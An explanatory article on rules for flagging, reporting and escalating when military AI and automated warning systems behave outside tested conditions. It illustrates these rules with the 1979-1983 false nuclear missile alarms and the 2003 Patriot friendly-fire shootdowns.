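# Duties to flag, report and escalate when military AI behaves outside tested conditions

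## What it means to flag, report and escalate

Duties to flag, report and escalate apply when a military AI system operates outside the conditions in which it was tested, or does something its users did not expect. They set out what the system must signal, what the operator, who runs the system and sees its output first, must tell others, and which superior must then decide. The systems range from guns that pick out drones by radar and camera to software that sorts surveillance images for intelligence staff. With weapons, the main worry is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

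### Testing and approval

An armed force approves a weapon for use against certain targets, in certain kinds of places, by crews with certain training. In developmental testing, engineers try out the parts and then the whole system, in simulation and on ranges. A test organisation then carries out operational testing, which puts the system through something closer to real service. A system's tested conditions are the environments, targets, inputs and uses in which testers have measured its performance and officials have accepted that performance.

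The US Department of Defense sets out its version of this process in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its directive on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The directive commits the department to AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing within those uses throughout the system's life. Commanders in the field must also keep to those uses. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development starts and three must approve it again before troops get it. Approval can in effect lapse when the weapon changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a change to the weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, sends it back for more testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) starts from the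 premise that the fewer decisions the operator makes, the more often testers have to return to the system as its abilities grow.

None of this is a guarantee. The 2023 directive calls for testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated. The earlier wording was "ensure", and Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called the new phrase a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, for the reasons below. American officials are now revising the directive again, according to a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*).

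### Why a learned model can fail without warning

Many air defence systems in service follow rules that a programmer wrote. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the usual logic, in which sensors detect an incoming object and the weapon fires if the object's speed and path fall within set ranges. Anyone with access to the code can work out how the weapon will respond to an object at a given speed, though not whether that object is a missile or an aeroplane.

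A learned model has no such rule. Developers show it many labelled examples, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Suppose a gun that guards an air base against drones uses a model to sort objects detected by its camera and radar into "hostile drone", "friendly drone" and "bird". A typical model of this kind computes a score for each label, then scales the scores so that they add up to 100 percent. If a pilot flies over the fence on a paramotor, hanging under a fabric wing with a small engine on his back, none of the labels fits. The scores still have to add up to 100, so the screen may well show "hostile drone, 91 percent". A wrong label looks the same on the screen as a right one and sometimes has an equally high score, so the operator may get no warning comparable to the rattle of a failing engine.

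The paramotor is an out-of-distribution input, meaning data unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the model. Test results can't establish a model's error rate in the field when it encounters such inputs. Suppose the gun's model made errors on 2 percent of its test cases, and one in ten encounters in the field involves a type of aircraft that the tests left out. If the 2 percent rate holds for the familiar nine-tenths, those encounters contribute 1.8 percentage points of error. The tests put no limit on the error rate for the remaining tenth, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.8 percent.

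The testers could have included the paramotor, but the ICRC points out that testers cannot try every input a system might meet, or even know what share of the possible inputs they have covered. Its report dates from 2019, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so it is no guide to how often today's models go wrong. A better model may well handle the unfamiliar aircraft, but the ICRC's point still holds because nobody has measured how the model performs on inputs that were left out of testing.

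The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, describes AI models as often complex, partly random, and dependent on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Testers must therefore hold back an independent set of data that the developers never see, and include examples unlike the training data. They must also find out whether users can interpret what the system does outside its "expected performance envelope", and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. This last requirement treats the operator as a safeguard. The manual concentrates on supervised learning (training from labelled examples). It leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, including models that write text and answer questions, until test procedures for them mature.

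### Three kinds of surprise

The paramotor is an example of a new environment, one containing something the tests did not include. Snow on the ground, a new model of drone or an enemy's use of paint as a disguise can also create one. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers on a stop sign caused a self-driving car's image recognition to mistake it for a speed limit sign, and says that users in war have to assume the enemy is constantly attempting such tricks. Software can sometimes detect a new environment. A runtime monitor, a separate program that watches a system in use and can raise an alarm or switch it to a safer mode, may detect that the incoming data look unlike the training data.

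Odd behaviour in familiar conditions is harder to catch. Suppose the weather is fine and the drones are the same quadcopters used on the test range, but the gun turns away from the nearest one to follow another two kilometres away. The cause may be a software update, a worn sensor, or two programs that work well separately but conflict when combined. The Department of Defense testing manual calls one variety emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected patterns that nobody programmed and that arise when simple components interact inside a complex system. A monitor that only compares inputs with the training data will not raise an alert, because the inputs are ordinary, so somebody has to know how the gun normally behaves to notice the problem.

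Another case is unapproved use, such as when a sergeant notices that the gun's camera is excellent and tells the crew to point it at the road and pick out suspicious cars. The equipment may run exactly as it did the day before, and no sensor measures the change in purpose. The sergeant who gave the order and the operator who carried it out are best placed to notice the change, but they also have a reason to keep quiet.

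These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A new environment calls for more testing, odd behaviour calls for repairing or withdrawing the system, and unapproved use calls for a halt until someone with the authority approves it. But an operator often cannot tell at the time which problem she faces. Under a sensible rule, she would act on what she can see and leave the diagnosis to others. The Pentagon's definition of failure is broad enough for this because it covers both malfunctions and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

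Before certain autonomous weapons are fielded, the Department of Defense directive also requires a regime for monitoring changes in environment, data inputs and use. Monitoring of military AI projects more generally is less certain. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten such projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so their officials may not have been able to know yet.

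### Chain of command and rules of engagement

A chain of command is the line of authority that runs from a country's political leaders through its senior commanders to the soldier at the console. It carries orders down and information up. At each level, an officer may decide some matters alone and must pass others to the level above. One bill in the U.S. Congress, which has not become law, defines the "designated commander" of each autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain with operational or administrative authority over that weapon. The engineers and testers who know the software best are usually outside the chain, so a message can reach the top without reaching anyone who could repair the model.

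Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and how military units may use force. For the gun at the air base, they might allow fire only within a certain radius, only at aircraft that the crew has identified as hostile, and only with an officer's consent when civil aircraft are nearby. They can be stricter than the law of war. The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow them, along with that law and the weapon's safety rules. Most rules of engagement concern the target and the threat it poses rather than doubts about the weapon's software, so a gunner could satisfy every rule about the target while relying on a label that the software got wrong.

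### Flag, report, escalate

A flag is a signal that something unexpected is happening. In the paramotor example, the gun's runtime monitor raises a flag when it finds that the radar return resembles nothing in the training data and displays "unknown type" on the screen. People can raise flags too. If the monitor had missed the aircraft and the gunner had said "that's no drone" into her headset, her remark would also have been a flag.

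She then tells the duty air defence officer what the gun has labelled and what she can see. This is a report, an account of what happened, given to a superior or a safety body. A report does not transfer the decision, so if the officer answers only "understood", she still decides whether to fire.

Escalating means handing over that choice. She asks the officer to decide because he has the list of civil flights and the authority to order the gun to fire or hold fire. Until he answers, the gun tracks the aircraft but does not shoot. This is its fallback, which is what a system does while it waits for a human decision. Other systems may return to base or carry on.

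Any of these steps can happen without the others. A flag that nobody passes on protects one crew for one evening. A written report the next morning comes too late for the pilot, though it may help the next base that buys the same gun. A crew can also escalate perfectly, get a good decision and never write any of it down. Crews are most tempted to skip the written record after a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An example is when the pilot lands in a field and nobody is hurt, but the model still misclassifies paramotors as drones.

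### The six parts of a complete rule

"Report anything unusual" is an order that sounds responsible and settles almost nothing. A complete rule has to fix six things.

| Part | What the rule must settle | A possible rule for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the duty | The screen shows "unknown type", or the gunner doubts the label |
| Who acts | Which person or program must do something | The gunner |
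| Recipient | Who gets the message, and who gets the decision | The duty air defence officer at once; the gun's test team afterwards |
| Deadline | How fast each step must happen | Ten seconds to call, thirty more to decide, a written report by the end of the shift |
| Fallback | What the system does in the meantime | Track the aircraft, hold fire |
| Record | What evidence someone must keep | Radar track, images, the model's label, the officer's decision |

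It is easy to make the trigger too broad or too narrow. Crews learn to dismiss the alarm if every bird sets it off, but a rule triggered only by on-screen warnings will miss odd behaviour in familiar conditions and unapproved use, since a warning may not appear in those cases.

The deadline and the fallback depend on each other. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 72 seconds. The invented rule above uses 40 of those seconds for talking, and if the officer has not answered by then, the gunner's only instruction is to keep holding fire. That is right if the target is a paramotor but may get people killed if it is a drone with a bomb, and whoever writes the rule has to choose with both cases in mind. The ICRC points out that stopping is not always safe, since a self-driving car that halts by itself on a busy highway creates a new danger. One safeguard it suggests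 for weapons is an alert before every attack, with enough time left for a person to intervene, but a gun built to beat incoming drones has little time available.

Who receives a report determines whether anyone learns from the event. Under the Department of Defense testing manual, test organisations must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment and support the monitoring of fielded systems, including automatic alerts and a way to revert to earlier versions or safer modes. They can document only the events they hear about, and if a rule names only the gunner's superior as the recipient, the report may never reach them. They also need the radar track and the images, because without these they have little to analyse.

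A recent American order on counter-drone weapons has several of the six parts, but it guards against acting too late rather than too soon. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they must send these cases to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. The order therefore has a trigger, someone who must act, a recipient and a form of record, though Vincent mentions no deadline or fallback. Because it concerns requests for approval, it probably doesn't cover a gunner who holds fire for forty seconds. It still creates a written record of some hesitation, whereas a crew that fires too soon at a type of aircraft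 missing from the gun's tests would leave a record only under some other rule.

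## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

Around 1980, the Americans who watched for Soviet nuclear missiles could escalate a warning through three kinds of conference call, each with more senior people than the last. Senators, auditors and the Pentagon investigated after a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and their records show almost minute by minute how this procedure worked.

These warning systems ran on conventional computers that followed written instructions, for example to compare the heat a satellite had detected with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. None used a learned model, so their failures don't show how often an image classifier will be wrong. But the crews had the same problem as the gunner, because a screen showed a threat and they had minutes to decide whether to believe it.

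### The three conferences

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described to the Senate Armed Services Committee how the warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. The results went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command center; and that center's backup in Maryland.

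When data were ambiguous, duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference to compare their information. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites at the same time, then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which could also order initial measures to protect the forces. The President would become involved only if the threat persisted.

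| Conference | Who joined | What started it | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | A detection, ambiguous data or a change to the sensors | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD's commander judged a threat possible | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | The threat persisted | None, then or earlier |

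There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Conferences on possible threats averaged about two a week. The first level, which took little effort, therefore handled nearly every alarm. This was necessary because real attacks are so rare that almost any alarm will be false.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the audit office of Congress, lists five threat assessment conferences. The fifth, on 6 June 1980, is probably listed by mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, puts the alarm below that level. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that faulty computers or communications equipment might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these faults before June 1980, so the earlier ones cannot be counted.

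Hart and Goldwater give no time limit for any of the conferences. In practice, the conferences had to finish before a missile could arrive, about thirty minutes after launch from the Soviet Union and possibly much sooner from a submarine, so time spent on one left less for the next. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, wrote after an alarm in October 1979 that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

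The procedure worked well in March 1980. The Soviets fired missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and the computers projected that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that he joined the conference call within a minute. It ended four minutes later, once the officers knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

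### November 1979: a test that looked real

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that existed only in a test scenario. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and the computers had automatically sent the warning to other command centers. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

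Doubts arose within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes and saw no need for a missile attack conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

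Some aircraft had already taken off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) lists ten fighters and the President's emergency airborne command post, which left without him. Sources disagree on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had received an order to do so. Brown's version seems more likely because he gave it in a secret memo to the President within two weeks of the event, though he had reason to play the episode down. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that missile launch centers received a preliminary warning, which may explain the difference.

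NORAD was testing software on its warning computers when simulated attack data somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive calls the popular account, in which someone loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. They paid for one afterwards, at a cost the GAO puts at $16 million.

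### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

The next false alarms began on 28 May 1980, when a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Everyone recognised this as an error and nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Less than two minutes after the first warning, SAC still ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, adds that twelve minutes into the alarm the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220, all of which had supposedly landed.

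The cause was a faulty circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD continuously sent the other posts test messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so the people best placed to judge the warning could not see the false numbers.

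The officers had good reasons to doubt the warning, because their sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts had different numbers. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered other measures. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for takeoff and left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Officers could not use a conference at that level to reassure others without also starting preparations for war.

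The June 1980 alarm is also the more likely occasion of a famous phone call that Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, dated to November 1979. Gates wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The November alarm came in the morning, but the June alarm came in the middle of the night and produced counts of 200 and 2,020. Kimball dates the call to 3 June.

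NORAD installed a program to catch any repeat of the error. Despite this, the false numbers returned on 6 June while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD said it had "no confidence" in the displays, and the duty officers did not escalate beyond a missile display conference.

NORAD's lasting repairs were a line-check format that nobody could confuse with an attack warning and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. On 12 and 27 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures that barred commanders from moving forces on computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat.

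### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union put its own warning satellites on combat duty in 1982. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel who commanded a shift at their control centre south of Moscow, later said the authorities had rushed the system into service and that he knew it had faults.

The political climate was also worse than in 1979. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September 1983. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a secret American review from 1990 concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

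Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that a satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system misidentified it as the flame of a rocket.

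Petrov's former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, disclosed the alarm in the 1990s, so Petrov is not the only source for it. Accounts of Petrov's instructions and his reasons for acting as he did rest largely on his own recollection, in interviews with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013, among others. As he remembered it, his job was to register launches and report them up the chain of command, and the rules told him to rely on the computer. Staff who watched the satellite images saw no missile, but the rules treated these staff only as support. No rule said how long he could think before reporting.

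Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the 1983 warning as false. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would not send only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The warning had also passed the computer's many checks so quickly that he was suspicious. Ground radars did not confirm an attack, but they could detect a missile only once it had risen above their horizon, so at first the lack of confirmation proved little. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. He may have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were at the time, as people often do after a decision turns out well.

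### Independent sensors

In November 1979 and June 1980, people stopped the escalation by comparing the warnings on screen with data from sensors that the fault had not affected. They could do this because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. The faulty circuit in June was in the equipment that sent messages out of NORAD, so sensors reporting only through NORAD would not have provided a check on it, however many there were. Anyone who wants to check a machine's output against a second source has to find out where data from the two sources first passes through the same equipment. At the air base, the gun's crew cannot check the camera against the radar if they see only the label that one model produces from both.

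Checking a warning against independent sensors also takes time, and an attack from a submarine close to the coast might leave almost none. In 1979 the Carter administration had recently added to its war plan an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way, which could require a commander to act before a second sensor reported. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. The analyst Bruce Blair later argued that this option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

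The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the good outcomes prove much, because officers might have reacted differently if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if the alarm had come during a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes the scepticism of November 1979 partly to low tension. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. In testimony four years after its review, the GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments are compatible, since bombers with their engines running are still several decisions away from an attack, but Sagan's point means that a few false alarms in calm periods can't show how the same people would react in a crisis.

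### Who states the confidence

A confidence level is useful only if it comes from someone who has checked the warning. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that on 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In 1983 the Soviet computer gave its false warning its highest rating. Both systems were rating their own readings, and whatever makes such a reading wrong can also make its rating high. By contrast, when NORAD expressed "no confidence" on 6 June 1980, its staff had compared the displays with the sensors.

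When an operator passes on a machine's output, what he adds to it matters. If Petrov had only forwarded the warning, his superiors would have received a report of five missiles with a top reliability rating. They would not have learned that the men watching the images saw nothing, or that the shift commander thought the warning had passed the checks too easily. They would also have had less time than he did. Someone above him might still have asked the right questions, so we cannot conclude that he alone prevented a war. But each officer who forwards a warning without comment gives the next officer the impression that somebody has already examined it.

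The opposite rule, that operators pass on only the warnings they believe, is no better. Petrov thought he had an even chance of being wrong, and an officer who suppresses a real warning takes the decision away from everyone above him. In June 1980 Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A better rule would have the operator forward the output at once, with his own assessment and a list of which sensors agree and which have not yet had time to detect anything.

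The people who receive that message still need something to do while they wait. SAC had its bomber crews start their engines on almost any warning but stay on the ground. Brown explained in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the bombers no longer flew round-the-clock patrols, so crews had to get ready at the first sign of an attack, however doubtful, or risk losing their aircraft on the runway. Starting the engines took little effort and crews could undo it in minutes, but it was still risky because Soviet officers might detect the preparations and begin their own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews, but only "under most conditions", according to Hart and Goldwater.

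## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The battery crews had the same problem as the officers who watched for Soviet missiles, but they had a minute or less to solve it, and the equipment that raised the alarm could also fire.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where soldiers watch symbols on screens. The computer classifies each object by programmed criteria, such as its flight path, rather than with a learned model. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

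In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there is far more traffic and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step, and the Army came to rely on it.

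### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

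The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but the checks behind those rules were inadequate. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for the unencrypted query, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

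The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting might also have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

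In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist who had lived with a Patriot unit, recalls that other batteries first heard that the Tornado's crew were at fault. Early press reports said the crew had failed to switch on their IFF transponder. The British inquiry concluded that the navigator had not switched it off and that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry also listed the transponder as a contributory factor, but it was one of eight, and most of the others concerned Patriot.

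### The F-16, 24 March

The next day an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explained in its summary that the pilot believed he was facing an enemy missile site. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

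Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic to take cover, and that the radar had identified the F-16 as a foe. If so, nobody was at the screens to make a decision. Any rule that relies on the operator to notice odd behaviour fails when the operator has a good reason to leave the console.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

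After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the engagement mode on automatic. A launcher on standby could not fire until someone ordered it to "ready". Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its position. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Riggs's unnamed Army sources add that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point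 on the second battery, and that the track was unlike any false track its crew had seen before.

The tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire at once. Two missiles destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Riggs, the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found violations of the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, though the published summary did not describe them.

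It is still unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the crews mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that radar interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, homed in on the nearest aircraft. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries placed close together picked up each other's signals. If he is right, one source of interference could have misled both batteries, so the reports that reassured the command centre were not independent. In 1980, by contrast, the false data had looked different at different command posts.

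A recording might have settled the matter, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working that night. He adds that soldiers had often complained to his team about how frequently the recorders broke down.

The standby order failed because it added a step without requiring any further judgement. An officer could bring the launchers to ready without checking the target's speed or asking whether any friendly aircraft were nearby. The effect of "ready" also depended on the mode, because it prepared a battery in semi-automatic mode but released the missiles in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The order also did not address the false tracks, the unreliable IFF or the poor communications.

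The Air Force then took a much blunter measure, withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* reports that commanders also barred fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The approval rule was a real duty to escalate, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested against one.

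### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had revealed it. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, too few aircraft were correctly identified during exercises and tests in the region. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, told the magazine that joint tests had found related communications problems in the early 1990s.

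The error that killed the Tornado's crew was on record too. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, quotes Paul Scharre's finding that testers had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles during operational testing. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

After the Gulf War, Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode, and he urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful with it. He "got nowhere", and summarised his case in an unpublished paper in 1992. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, and he says his field can foresee the kinds of error far better than their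 timing or number. But the developers could have trained crews for the error without knowing when it would happen.

People noticed the false tracks when they later appeared. A Patriot battery in Jordan saw them before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, where the information could have minimised the problem. Riggs's own team watched false missiles appear on screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down an F-18.

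An officer in that battalion wrote daily reports about the false tracks and said the reports went to higher command. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement. White's father says the only warning his son and his fellow pilots received was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

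This inaction probably had several causes. *Machine Failing* emphasises how the Pentagon bought software. The contractor worked through design, development and testing in sequence, and soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changes to the basic design had become slow and expensive. The study also cites a precedent from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it, and no one who knew how crews used it was in a position to correct them.

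Hawley gives more weight to Patriot's earlier success. The Army was proud of the system after the Gulf War, then cut crews' training and experience. The two accounts differ over the remedy, since a better purchasing process would not have made a complacent Army listen. Neither fully explains the false tracks in Kuwait, where users noticed the fault, reported it and brought in the manufacturer within weeks. Their messages reached people who could not diagnose the problem, and the people who could have warned the pilots did not.

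### Trusting the screen

Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that Army investigators criticised Patriot's culture for "trusting the system without question". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In Scharre's reconstruction of the Tornado incident, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot, and did. More generally, Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

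Trusting the computer was a mistake even if it was very accurate, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were three million such observations and the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would have shown three false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so a quarter of the missile symbols would have been wrong. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks during the war. With 200 of them, about 96 percent of the symbols would have been false, although crews recognised many of these as false. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

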